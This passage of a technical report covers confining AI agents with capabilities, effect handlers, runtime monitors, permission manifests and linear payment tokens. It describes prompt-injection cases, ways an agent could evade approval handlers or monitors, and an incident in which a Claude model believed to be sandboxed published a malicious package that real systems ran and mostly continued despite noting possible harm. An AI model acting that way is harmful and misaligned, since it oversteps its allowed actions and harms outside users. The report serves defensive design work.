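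Boebert's argument applies when a capability is only a string of bits, such as an API key. An agent with a key in its context can copy it into any message it sends. Miller's model also leaves out covert channels. A program without a network capability might still signal a secret by varying how long it takes to answer.

Miller and colleagues dispute a third claim, that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists, which record who may use each resource. Both can describe the same rights at a given moment, but they differ in how rights change and in how programs refer to resources. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two are fundamentally different.

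### A capability hidden in a function

Functions make references harder to trace. A *closure* is a function together with the variables it uses from the place where the programmer defined it. In ordinary Scala, both of these closures have the type `Invoice => Boolean`:

```scala
val byOrder = (inv: Invoice) => orders.contains(inv.order)
val leaky   = (inv: Invoice) => { net.send(inv.text); orders.contains(inv.order) }
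```

Code that receives the function `leaky` can send invoices over the network, although the function's type doesn't mention `net`. A reviewer would have to find the function's definition to discover this. Brachthäuser, Schuster and colleagues observe in *Effects, Capabilities, and Boxes* (2022) that hiding capabilities in closures keeps signatures short, but a function then cannot require its arguments to avoid certain effects.

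Scala 3's *capture checking* puts the hidden capabilities into the type:

| Value | Function | Capabilities it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| `T` | `A -> B` | None |
| `T^{c}` | `A ->{c} B` | `c` |
| `T^{c, d}` | `A ->{c, d} B` | `c` and `d` |
| `T^` | `A => B` | Any |

The plain arrow `->` marks a pure function, one that holds no capabilities. A value with a smaller capture set can be used wherever the program allows a larger one. With `<:` for "is a subtype of", this gives

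`T <: T^{c} <: T^{c, d} <: T^`

*Capturing Types* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Odersky and colleagues, 2023) adds a second way for one set of capabilities to count as smaller than another, which suits attenuated capabilities. If `payAcme` has the type `Payee^{account}`, its rights come from `account`, so the set `{payAcme}` counts as smaller than `{account}`. A function that holds only `payAcme` can therefore be used where the program allows `account`, but a function that holds `account` can't be used where the program allows only `payAcme`.

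Now suppose that a library function selects invoices with a test that must be pure:

```scala
def select(batch: List[Invoice], test: Invoice -> Boolean): List[Invoice]

select(batch, byOrder)   // accepted
select(batch, leaky)     // rejected
```

`byOrder` uses only `orders`, a list of plain data, so its capture set is empty and it has the required type. `leaky` uses `net`, so its type is `Invoice ->{net} Boolean`. The required type allows only an empty capture set, so the compiler reports an error. Wrapping `leaky` in another function does not avoid the error, because a closure also captures whatever the functions it calls have captured. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues prove, for a core version of the language, that the capture set in a value's type includes every capability the value captures at run time.

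### Capabilities that last for one block

Capture sets can also limit how long a right lasts. The function below opens an account, passes it to a block of code and closes it when the block finishes. `T` is the type of the block's result.

```scala
def withAccount[T](name: String)(block: Payer^ => T): T

val paid = withAccount("company") { account =>
  account.pay(acme, 100)
  100
}                                   // accepted

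val later = withAccount("company") { account =>
  () => account.pay(acme, 100)
}                                   // rejected
```

The first block pays and returns a number. The second returns a closure that would pay when called, after the account had closed. That closure has the type `() ->{account} Unit`, but `T` has to make sense outside the block, where the name `account` does not exist. No suitable `T` exists, so the compiler rejects the program. As Odersky and colleagues explain, the compiler also rejects programs that try to pass the capability out inside a container or through an outside variable. The `gate` object in E achieves something similar, but the expiry shows up only when a call fails.

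Tracking also makes global capabilities acceptable. Traditional capability languages ban them because any code could use them. The program's entry point therefore has to receive every capability and pass it down through each function that needs it. In Scala, a function that prints through the global `Console.out` has that name in its capture set, so it cannot be passed to `select`. A global object that uses `Console` has to declare this in a `uses` clause. Programmers can therefore add capability checking without rearranging a whole program.

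Originally, a capture set could name only individual capabilities. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* adds *classifiers*, which group capabilities into kinds, so that a type can permit or exclude a whole kind. A developer could then rule out all network capabilities without listing each one.

Scala's *Capture Checking* page still describes the feature as a research project, and programmers have to turn it on with an experimental import. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that capture checking took less than 15% of the total compile time for Scala's standard library. SoftwareMill's *Understanding Capture Checking in Scala* calls the error message for a program that tries to return an open file from its block "quite complex and opaque". An agent would have to rely on messages like this to repair its rejected code.

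### Capabilities or effects?

Capture sets and effect sets look alike, but they record different things. Gordon (2020), in *Designing with Static Capabilities and Effects*, describes the difference as one between using something and mentioning it. Suppose that an agent prepares payments for a manager to approve:

```scala
val prepare = (amount: Amount) => () => payAcme.pay(amount)
```

Calling `prepare(100)` pays nothing. It returns a second function, which makes the payment when the manager runs it. The two approaches give `prepare` these types:

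```
Effects:   Amount -> {} (() -> {Pay} Unit)
Captures:  Amount ->{payAcme} () ->{payAcme} Unit
```

The effect type shows that preparing a payment is harmless but running the result is not. The capture type shows only that both functions hold `payAcme`, so a reviewer who wanted to let the agent prepare payments unattended would find the effect type more useful.

Gordon met this problem in programs with graphical interfaces. In most such programs, only the main thread (a thread is a separately running part of the program) may update the window, while background threads do slow work. A background thread must not change an on-screen label directly, but it usually holds a reference to the label so that it can send the main thread a closure that makes the change. Banning such references would rule out essentially all code written for existing interface libraries, so Gordon and colleagues built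 an effect system with two effects, one for code that may update the interface and one for code that is safe on any thread.

Capabilities are more useful than effect types when nobody can inspect the code, as with a precompiled library or a plug-in loaded at run time. An effect system has to analyze such code or trust its stated effects, but a capability system can limit the code by controlling what it receives, provided the language has no ambient authority.

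Capabilities also work better than effects when it matters which object the code uses. Lucassen found that one variable name can refer to many memory locations, and an effect such as "pays from `x`" has the same drawback. The effect also means nothing outside the function that defines `x`. With capabilities, the limit is part of the type of the variable that holds the account. Gordon considers capabilities usually preferable for problems they can handle, such as checking that a method is pure, because they are simpler.

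Capabilities can also simplify the types of functions that take other functions. Scala's `map`, like Effekt's, needs no effect variable, because its parameter has the ordinary type `A => B`, which allows any capabilities. Brachthäuser and colleagues contrast this with a short Koka function that catches exceptions and rethrows them with a new message. Koka correctly infers a type that lists the exception effect twice for one argument, which they expect to surprise learners.

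System C, a language by Brachthäuser and colleagues, combines the two approaches. A function that the program only passes down as an argument can use any capability in scope, and its type stays short. To return or store the function, the programmer has to *box* it, which writes its capabilities into its type, and code can unbox it only where those capabilities are still in scope. They proved the system sound and checked the core proofs by computer. The compiler also tracks the capabilities of unboxed functions but shows them only on request, so a reviewer reading only the source text will not see them listed.

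## How can an effect handler intercept an agent's actions?

So far, `pay` in the invoice program has been a library function that always does the same thing. To test the program without spending money, or to have a manager approve each payment, a developer would have to change the library or supply a different object. An effect handler makes this easier because the program only requests a payment, and handler code outside the program determines what happens in response.

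When a program raises an exception, an enclosing block of code can catch it and do something else instead. In *Handlers of Algebraic Effects*, Plotkin and Pretnar (2009) generalized exception handlers to any *algebraic effect*, which is an effect that a set of operations and equations can describe. For example, memory has the operations of reading and writing, and one of its equations is that a read returns the last value written.

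### What the handler receives

Suppose the first invoice is from Acme, for 100. When the program reaches the payment, four things happen:

1. The program requests the operation `pay` with the arguments `acme` and `100`.
2. The runtime suspends the program and finds the nearest enclosing handler for `pay`.
3. The handler receives the arguments and a *continuation*, a function that stands for everything the program still had to do. Here that means logging the invoice number, going through the remaining invoices and returning the summary.
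4. The handler can call the continuation, which resumes the program as though `pay` had just returned. It can also drop the continuation, which ends the program there, or call it several times.

Plotkin and Pretnar (2013), in *Handling Algebraic Effects*, give the exact rule. Let H be a handler with the clause `op(z), k -> N`. Suppose that the program requests `op` with the argument V and would then continue as M, where y stands for the operation's result. The runtime evaluates N instead, with V in place of z, and with

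M[W/y] handled with H

in place of every k(W). M[W/y] means M with W in place of y. The resumed program is again under H, so the same handler deals with every later payment. The clause N itself runs outside H, so if N requests a payment, that request goes to the next handler out.

### Five handlers for `pay`

In the clauses below, `s` is the supplier, `a` the amount and `k` the continuation. The function `transfer` contacts the bank, and `stopped` is a summary reporting that the program ended early.

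```
perform:   pay(s, a), k -> transfer(s, a); k()
refuse:    pay(s, a), k -> stopped
ask:       pay(s, a), k -> if approve(s, a) then { pay(s, a); k() } else stopped
log:       pay(s, a), k -> record(s, a); pay(s, a); k()
simulate:  pay(s, a), k -> k()
```

The `perform` handler does what the library function did before. The `refuse` handler never calls `k`, so the program ends at its first payment request, perhaps with files still open. A handler can instead refuse by calling `discontinue`, from OCaml's *Effect.Deep* library, which resumes the program by raising an exception at the point of the request, so the program's own cleanup code can run.

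The `ask` and `log` handlers request `pay` again inside their clauses. Those requests go to the next handler out, so a developer can nest the handlers:

```
perform { ask { log { payInvoices(orders) } } }
```

Here `log` is closest to the program and records every payment the program requests, including those the manager refuses. If `ask` and `log` were swapped, `log` would record only approved payments. The first order is better for detecting prompt injection, because a refused payment to an unknown supplier is a useful warning.

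The `simulate` handler resumes the program without paying anyone. The program then adds the invoice number to `/work/payments.log`, which is still the real file, and the accounting software imports a payment that never took place. A proper simulation of this program therefore needs a handler for `append` too. Similarly, Plotkin and Pretnar's example of a handler that limits output discards whatever the program writes after a set number of characters and lets the program continue. A cap on payments that worked this way would also leave false entries in the log.

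Handling changes the effect type. If a program has the effects ε, and a handler deals with the operations in H using clauses whose own effects are ε_h, then the handled program has the effects

(ε \ H) ∪ ε_h.

For `payInvoices`, with its declared effects {ReadFile, WriteFile, Pay}, the five handlers give these results:

| Handler | Use of the continuation | Effects after handling |
|---|---|---|
| `perform` | Calls it once | {ReadFile, WriteFile, Network} |
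| `refuse` | Drops it | {ReadFile, WriteFile} |
| `ask` | Calls it once if a person approves | {ReadFile, WriteFile, Approve, Pay} |
| `log` | Calls it once | {ReadFile, WriteFile, Record, Pay} |
| `simulate` | Calls it once | {ReadFile, WriteFile} |

`Pay` disappears from the type even when the handler is `perform`, which really moves money. A reviewer should therefore read the type of the agent's program before any handler surrounds it, and check separately which handlers will surround it. Those handlers belong to the trusted computing base, because an agent that could write its own could replace `ask` with `perform`.

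### Resuming twice

Some languages let a handler call its continuation more than once because this is useful for searching. Muhcu, Schuster and colleagues also mention parsing, logic programming and probabilistic programming as uses. Suppose an invoice could match either of two orders, and the program requests an operation `choose` to pick one. A search handler could resume the program with the first order, resume it again from the same point with the second, and keep the better summary. But the rest of the program includes a payment, and resuming from an earlier point doesn't undo it, so Acme gets paid twice.

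The result is worse if the payment handler itself resumes twice, as in `transfer(s, a); k(); k()`. Each run of the continuation reaches the next request under the same handler, so the number of payments doubles with each invoice. The first invoice is paid once, the second twice and the nth 2ⁿ⁻¹ times, which makes 1,023 payments for a folder of ten invoices. The handled program has the same effect type as it does under `perform`.

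Tang, Hillerström and colleagues found a fault of this kind in Links, a research language (*Soundly Handling Linearity*, 2023). Links has *linear types*, whose values a program must use exactly once, and applies them to communication channels. Tang and colleagues wrote a program that should send an integer and then a string. Their handler resumed it twice, so the receiver got a second integer where it expected the string, and the program crashed. The compiler accepted the program because it counted how often the code used the channel, but not how often the handler would run that code.

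Their repair labels each operation according to whether the code after it may hold a value that needs to be used exactly once. If it may, the compiler rejects any handler that calls the continuation twice. It also rejects handlers that drop the continuation, so a version of `refuse` for such a program would have to resume it with a result such as "declined". Other designs allow a continuation to go unused:

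- OCaml checks while the program runs. A second call to the same continuation raises an exception, before any second payment. Muhcu and colleagues attribute OCaml's restriction to the difficulty of implementing repeated resumption efficiently.
- *Capture Now, Consume Later* (2025) describes a type system in which a wrapper, `resumeOnce`, turns a reusable continuation into one that a single call uses up. The compiler then rejects a second call.

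All these checks cover only the handler. If the folder contains the same invoice twice, the program will request two payments, and each handler will correctly resume once.

### The same script under different handlers

Handlers suit agent programs partly because a developer can change how a script runs without editing it. *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) implements handlers as a Python library and treats calls to a language model as operations. One set of handlers makes the calls one at a time, another makes them in parallel, and a third returns recorded responses for testing.

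Wang's main example is a script for Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model proposes several next steps, scores them and continues from the best. The task was the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Wang ran the script on three sets of numbers. With handlers that made the calls one at a time, it took 413 to 465 seconds. After Wang replaced one handler with a parallel version, the same script took 34 to 37 seconds. Wang reports an average speedup of 10.88 times, although the individual timings give speedups of 11 to 13 times.

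The experiment shows that handlers keep a script separate from the details of its execution, but it does not test whether they can confine the script. Because the script is ordinary Python, it can import a networking library and bypass every handler.

Because handlers are easy to swap, reviewers also have more to check. Wang needed an extra handler to keep printed results in their original order, since parallel calls finish at unpredictable times. If a developer made payments parallel in the same way, the company might pay later invoices before learning that the first payment had failed, even though the approved script had not changed.

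### A simulated write that stays visible

Under `simulate`, the invoice program's effects no longer include `Pay`, which is accurate because no payment can take place. But people run a simulation to find out what a program would do for real, and they can no longer see from the type that this one would pay someone.

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for agent systems designed to solve this problem. In the running example, an agent reads a code repository and proposes a patch, a person approves the patch, and the program applies it. In preview mode, a handler named `DryRun` intercepts the operation that applies the patch and resumes the program immediately. Tan and colleagues point out that ordinary effect types would miss two edits. A programmer could add a write to the reviewing agent, which should only read, and `DryRun` would remove that write from the agent's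 type. A programmer could also move the write ahead of the approval without changing any type.

ETAS therefore gives each piece of code a *request summary* as well as a set of effects:

Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε ▷ A

The first part is the usual effect judgement, in which ε contains the effects that no handler has dealt with. The summary A describes the possible sequences of requests, and it keeps a request even after a handler intercepts it. Write g for a request for approval, w for a payment and 1 for no request. A function that requests approval for one invoice and pays if the answer is yes has the summary

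g ; (1 ⊔ w)

where the semicolon means "followed by" and ⊔ means "or". If `simulate` handles the payment, w leaves ε but stays in A. When a handler's own clauses make requests, the compiler adds those to the summary too.

A developer can then write a rule such as `Approval.request >> Repo.apply`, which requires a request for approval before any write. For payments, the corresponding rule permits these sequences:

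1 ⊔ g ; (g ⊔ w)*

The star means any number of repetitions. The compiler compares the summary with the rule and reaches one of three decisions:

| Possible requests | Decision |
|---|---|
| Approval, then perhaps a payment | Accept |
| Payment, then approval | Reject |
| Either order, depending on a branch | Accept, with a check during the run |

The check in the last row is a *residual monitor*, a state machine that follows the program's requests as it makes them. It starts in a state where a payment is an error, and a request for approval moves it to a state where payments are allowed. The monitor checks each request before any handler does, so a simulated run that breaks the rule stops as a live one would. Tan and colleagues proved that every run under such a monitor obeys its rule.

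The rule is weaker than its name suggests. The monitor never leaves the second state, so a program could request approval for Acme's 100 and then pay forty other invoices. The monitor also checks only that the program asked, and relies on an `if` in the program to act on the answer. ETAS leaves it to the host, the trusted software that carries out real operations, to check the actual arguments and whether the person consented to this particular action. A reviewer who wants every payment to require approval has to check that the host enforces this.

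Tan and colleagues tested the checks on part of a coding agent that they wrote in ETAS. In 10 fixed scenarios, they used handlers to supply the model's replies and the tools' results. Four scenarios finished normally, six stopped where they should have, and all 19 requests were handled correctly. They also wrote six short programs for the compiler. It accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate mistakes, such as a missing approval or a forbidden write hidden by a handler. These tests show that the prototype follows its design on small cases. They did not include a live model that might get around the rules, and the language's designers chose the cases.

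One failure that motivated ETAS involved delegation. A user of the coding agent Goose reported that a session required approval for sensitive tools, but a second agent started by that session ran those tools without asking. In ETAS, the second agent's requests would count toward the first agent's summary, so the compiler or the monitor would catch the missing approval.

### Actions that no handler sees

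The ETAS proofs assume *complete mediation*, meaning that every real operation passes through the language's request mechanism. Real languages do not fully satisfy this assumption. According to OCaml's *Language extensions* manual, a request cannot cross a call from C code back into OCaml, and attempting this raises an exception. If C code opens a network connection directly, it makes no request, so no handler can intercept it.

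Security tests of Anthropic's Claude models had a much larger gap. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. The model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The simulation covered a fictional company's machines but not PyPI, so the upload was real. Similarly, a handler can simulate only the operations that pass through it.

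Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to the model's belief that everything was simulated. It revised this account in September 2026, after rerunning parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real. In the reruns, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling a model that its actions have no consequences is therefore a poor substitute for intercepting them.

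McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, proved what complete mediation would guarantee. McCann defines an operator G that wraps any handler h. For each request, G(h) first runs a series of checks, including one for permission. If they all pass, it runs h and records the event. If one fails, the program loops forever without doing anything further. McCann proved two main properties in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs:

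- *Safety*: whatever the program and the handler, no input or output takes place unless a check has approved it.
- *Transparency*: if every check passes, the program performs the same operations in the same order and returns the same result as it would without G.

Transparency means that a developer can add G to a working agent without changing what the agent does when it stays within its permissions. Safety is a narrower guarantee than it sounds, because the theorem holds whatever the checks examine, even if they approve every payment. One approval also covers everything h does for a single request, so the theorem would still hold if a faulty version of `perform` transferred the money twice.

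Both theorems are about a mathematical model, so they apply to an actual runtime only if it matches the model. McCann compared the verified specification with the runtime on more than 70,000 random sequences of requests and found no disagreement. McCann's companion paper, *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (2026), generalizes the results to any system that satisfies three axioms, and requires each handler to come with a proof that it preserves safety. It also proves that a program with an empty set of capabilities can make no requests except those for observability, such as log messages. These messages can contain any text, so a program that had been given the invoices could still copy them into a log for someone else to read.

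## How do permission manifests compare with permissions in types?

Effect types, capture sets and handlers help only if the agent writes its programs in a language that supports them. Agents often write Python, JavaScript or shell commands, whose interpreters don't check declared effects. For this code, a developer can write a permission manifest and leave enforcement to the software that installs or runs the program. Android phones have used manifests on a very large scale, and researchers have measured how accurately developers wrote them and how well users understood them.

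### How Android enforces a manifest

Every Android app comes with a file named `AndroidManifest.xml`. In the format that Android's developer documentation gives, an app that photographs invoices and sends them to a bookkeeper might include these lines:

```xml
<manifest ...>
    <uses-permission android:name="android.permission.CAMERA"/>
    <uses-permission android:name="android.permission.INTERNET"/>
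    <application ...> ... </application>
</manifest>
```

Early versions of Android showed the list to the user before installation. The user could accept all of it or cancel.

Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) worked out in *Android Permissions Demystified* how Android 2.2 enforced its 134 permissions. Each app runs in its own process, under an account with few rights. To find the phone's location, for example, the app calls a library, which passes the request to a separate system process. That process checks the app's permissions before it answers. The app could bypass a check in the library, because the library runs inside the app's own process.

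For internet access, Android instead adds permitted apps to a Linux user group, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) blocks apps outside the group from opening network connections. This works equally well for apps written in Java and in C.

### Unneeded permissions and unread warnings

Developers could not easily find out which permissions their apps needed, because Android's documentation gave the requirements of only 78 methods. Felt and colleagues found 1,259 methods that required permissions by running automated tests on a version of Android modified to record every permission check. They then built Stowaway, which finds the methods an app calls, works out the largest set of permissions the app could need, and compares this set with the manifest.

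About a third of 940 apps requested permissions they didn't need, usually just one. Many developers had misunderstood the rules. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which has that permission itself. Testing doesn't expose these mistakes, because an extra permission never causes an error.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In each study, about 17% looked at the permissions. In the second, 42% did not know that the list of permissions existed. Some others had stopped reading it, perhaps because about 90% of apps triggered a warning.

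Each survey respondent also answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, and only 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and about half of all answers were at least partly right. For the permission to make phone calls, which appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", 30 people correctly chose "Place phone calls", but 27 thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card.

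The researchers also had to correct their answer key for the camera question. They had assumed that apps needed permission to see or delete other apps' pictures, then discovered that every app could do both without any permission. The absence of a permission from a manifest is informative only if the platform requires permission for the operation.

### Asking at the moment of use

Since version 6.0, Android has asked for the riskier permissions while the app is running, when the user can see what the request is for. It still grants "normal" permissions at installation without asking. These include `INTERNET`, according to the Android guide by CodePath, a coding-education organization. An app that gets permission to read the user's contacts can therefore upload them without asking the user for network access. Since version 11, Android has also let users grant location, microphone or camera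 access just once, and has withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps left unused for months.

In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of runtime permission requests. They said they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted, but they may not have known what they were granting. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues found that only 6.1% of users could accurately work out what a permission group covers from the information on the phone.

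*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,719 people across 10 countries and regions. Users were more than twice as likely to deny a permission request they had not expected, and about half as likely to deny one that came with an explanation. The effect of explanations is a problem for agents, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for any request, including one caused by a prompt injection.

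### Deno and WebAssembly

Deno, a runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript, takes its permissions from the command line or a configuration file. The invoice program might start like this:

```sh
deno run --allow-read=/work/invoices --allow-write=/work/payments.log \
         --allow-env=BANK_KEY --allow-net=bank.example pay.ts
```

When a program tries to do anything else, Deno raises an error or asks the user. But Deno's *Security and permissions* explains that all code on one thread has the same permissions. Deno has no permission for payments, so the whole program gets the bank's address and the key to the account. A tampered `matches` could not upload invoices to a stranger's server, but it could read the key and pay the stranger. To prevent this, a developer can move `matches` into a web worker, a separate thread with fewer permissions.

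Some Deno flags let a script bypass the limits set by the others. With `--allow-run`, a script can start other programs, which run outside Deno's sandbox, and with `--allow-ffi` it can load compiled libraries that call the operating system directly. Deno recommends treating either flag as full access. Even permission to run one harmless program is dangerous if the script can also write to the program's folder, because the script can then replace the program.

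WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, has no instructions for opening files or network connections. Its code can affect the outside world only by calling functions that it imports from the *host*, the software that runs it. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, standardizes imports for files, clocks, networking and similar services. A developer can add others, such as a payment function:

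```wit
world invoices {
  import wasi:filesystem/preopens@0.2.0;
  import wasi:filesystem/types@0.2.0;
  import company:bank/payments;
  export run: func();
}
```

The host has to supply every import before the code starts. If someone adds a network call, the compiled file needs a networking import, and a host that doesn't supply it will refuse to start the program. The import list is therefore a sound limit on what the code can do, and it doesn't depend on the compiler. The list doesn't identify the folder, which the host chooses at launch. It can also be too long, since a Python program compiled this way usually includes the whole interpreter and the imports it might need.

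### Permission lists for agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code combine an operating-system sandbox with permission rules and requests for approval, as Zhou and colleagues describe. The rules typically compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns. Such rules can misjudge compound commands, which join several commands in one line.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) instead assigns an effect to each of a coding agent's four tools: `read` has the effect Read, `write` and `edit` have Write, and `bash`, which runs shell commands, has Exec. A hook can refuse a call before it runs and tell the model why. The system sets a limit for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output, so instructions hidden there cannot raise the limit.

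Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Since March 2025, its specification has let a server annotate a tool with hints such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. The protocol doesn't enforce these hints, so a server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the specification, clients must not trust annotations from untrusted servers. A client may use the hints to decide when to ask the user for approval, but a reviewer cannot treat them as limits on what a tool does.

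Agent frameworks enforce the list of tools an agent can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks and found that by default they don't authorize each call. An agent with a payment tool could then pay anyone. Agents also choose poorly among their tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time.

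### MiniScope and the number of approvals

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate the permissions an agent needs from its plan. They use *scopes*, the permissions in OAuth, a standard that lets one application use a person's account on another service without the password. Each scope allows certain methods, such as reading or deleting messages. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest total. MiniScope instead minimizes

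Σ cost(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 otherwise, and the chosen scopes must cover every planned call. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows.

The user then chooses "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Don't allow". MiniScope keeps the account credentials away from the agent and checks each call. In one example, a user asks the agent to answer an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete it. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail, which should make the user suspicious. If the agent already had full access, the deletion would go through, because MiniScope does not restrict what an agent does within a granted scope.

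Zhu and colleagues also checked the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offer for other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its permissions covered 50 methods, including ones that change and delete messages, when 32 would have been enough.

Counting the methods a scope allows is a crude measure of risk. Google has separate scopes for reading public calendar events and reading the user's own, but both allow the same methods, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. If two sets of scopes have the same score and neither contains the other, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

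MiniScope deliberately uses broad permissions because asking about every folder or recipient could cause *approval fatigue*, in which people approve requests without reading them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the simulated user's habits. The experiment measured how often people would have to decide, but not how carefully, because simulated users do not get tired.

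### Where types are more precise

| Declaration | Narrowest limit | Check that the list covers the code | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android manifest | A kind of resource or action | During the run | An app and its libraries |
| Deno flags | A folder, host or variable | During the run | A thread |
| WebAssembly imports | An imported function | Before the run | A component |
| MiniScope | An OAuth scope | On each tool call | An agent session |
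| Effect type | A kind of effect | Before the run | A function |
| Capability parameters | An object | Before the run | A function |

Manifests can be more specific than types. For example, a Deno flag can name a folder, which a plain effect type such as `{ReadFile}` cannot. Capabilities are more flexible than manifests when the resource exists only within an application. Zhou and colleagues mention a capability for all the files on one branch of a code repository. Their file library can also give a subagent access to a single subfolder at runtime.

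A type checker catches a missing permission before the program starts, while a runtime that enforces a manifest catches it only as the program runs. Neither rejects a permission that the code never uses. In a language that infers effects, however, the compiler can show the developer a shorter list that leaves out unused permissions. Android developers could get such a list only from an outside tool such as Stowaway.

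The clearest advantage of types over manifests is that they can limit part of a program. For example, the function `matches` can have an empty effect set while its caller makes payments. An Android app, by contrast, inherits the permission requirements of every library it includes. However, Java and .NET once used policy files to give different permissions to parts of one program.

### Sandboxes that need no compiler

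A manifest's main advantage is that it can work with any language. An operating-system sandbox enforces it in the kernel, which every program must go through to reach files and the network. Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, starts a process with access only to chosen folders and can also cut off its network access. The limits apply to Python, C and shell commands, and to any programs they start. A compiler bug cannot remove these limits, so the trusted computing base includes the kernel and the sandboxing tool but no compiler or capability library.

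The kernel can restrict the invoice program to the bank's server, but it cannot distinguish a payment to the supplier Acme from one to a stranger inside an encrypted connection. Zhou and colleagues therefore regard sandboxes and types as complementary. A developer can use types to restrict payments and a sandbox to contain the damage if the type checker has a bug.

### Working out the list from existing code

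Tools can also infer a permission list for code whose author never wrote one. Google's Capslock, released in 2023, does this for Go code. It builds a graph of which functions call which, then follows the calls from a package, through its dependencies, to sensitive operations in Go's standard library. It reports categories such as accessing files, using the network and running other programs, and can show a chain of calls that leads to each. A reviewer can compare the reports for two versions of a package and notice, for example, that an update to an invoice-matching library has added network access.

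Capslock's method resembles effect inference, but ordinary Go signatures do not list effects, so Capslock must analyze the code behind them. When a call could go to several functions, Capslock may include one that never runs there. It separately reports when a package uses C code, unsafe pointers or *reflection* (choosing what to call by name while the program runs), since these can hide operations from the analysis. Reflection also limited Stowaway's analysis. Of 900 apps that Stowaway analyzed automatically, 61% used reflection to call Android's own functions, and in 105 apps it could not resolve some of these calls.

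Capslock only reports what code can do, but a developer can turn its report into a manifest for a sandbox to enforce. The sandbox then blocks any network call that the analysis missed. If an agent has just written the code, someone should first compare the report with the task, because a manifest generated from the code will also permit any upload that a prompt injection added.

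## Can types and meters cap how much an agent spends?

The invoice program's manifest and effect type both allow payments, but neither limits how much the program can pay. An agent also costs money to run, because model providers charge for every call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, taken from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. In one, a loop in the coding agent Claude Code cost a user $235 in four days. Khan searched for such failures, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

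### A payment token that works once

Linear types, which Links uses for communication channels, can also limit payments. Suppose a library's payment function needs a token (the types here leave out effects):

```
payOnce : Invoice -> PayToken ⊸ Receipt
```

The arrow ⊸ marks a function that uses its argument exactly once. In an ordinary type system, every part of an expression may use all the names in Γ. A linear type system divides the linear names among the parts. Liepelt, Marshall and Orchard (2026), in *Same Coeffect, Different Base*, give this rule for calling a function f with an argument a:

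```
Γ₁ ⊢ f : A ⊸ B      Γ₂ ⊢ a : A
────────────────────────────────
Γ₁ + Γ₂ ⊢ f(a) : B
```

The sum Γ₁ + Γ₂ combines the two lists of names, but it is undefined if the same linear name appears in both. Building a pair of values divides the names in the same way. Now suppose an agent's program tries to pay two invoices with one token `t`:

```
(payOnce acme t, payOnce zenith t)
```

Each half needs `t` in its own list. The sum is therefore undefined, and the compiler rejects the program.

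Bernardy, Boespflug and colleagues (2017), in *Linear Haskell*, added linear functions to Haskell's main compiler. Their system gives each name a *multiplicity*, which is either 1 or ω (any number of times), and sets 1 + 1 = ω. It also multiplies, which catches a less obvious mistake:

```
map (\invoice -> payOnce invoice t) invoices
```

The token appears once in this line, but `map` may call its function many times. The compiler multiplies the token's single use by ω, gets ω, and rejects the line because the token allows only one use.

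A linear function's type restricts only how the function uses its argument, so the caller might still hold another reference to the same token. The library therefore has to hand out each token in a form that only linear code can receive, as Bernardy and colleagues do with open files.

"Exactly once" is also too strict for most payments, since an agent that finds no matching order should not have to pay. An *affine* type allows a value to be used at most once. *Graded types* generalize this by attaching a quantity, called a grade, to a value. In the language Granule, a grade can be a range, such as 0..1 for at most one use. *Replicate, Reuse, Repeat* (2022) gives an example in which two calls each use a number at most once, and the compiler adds 0..1 and 0..1 to get 0..2. A token with the grade 0..2 would allow at most two payments, but each could be for any amount.

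### Money that a program cannot copy

*Resources* (Blackshear, Dill and colleagues, 2020) describes Move, a programming language designed for the Libra blockchain. In Move, a coin is a *resource*, a linear value that programs can pass on but cannot copy or lose. Only the module that defines a resource type can create or destroy resources of that type.

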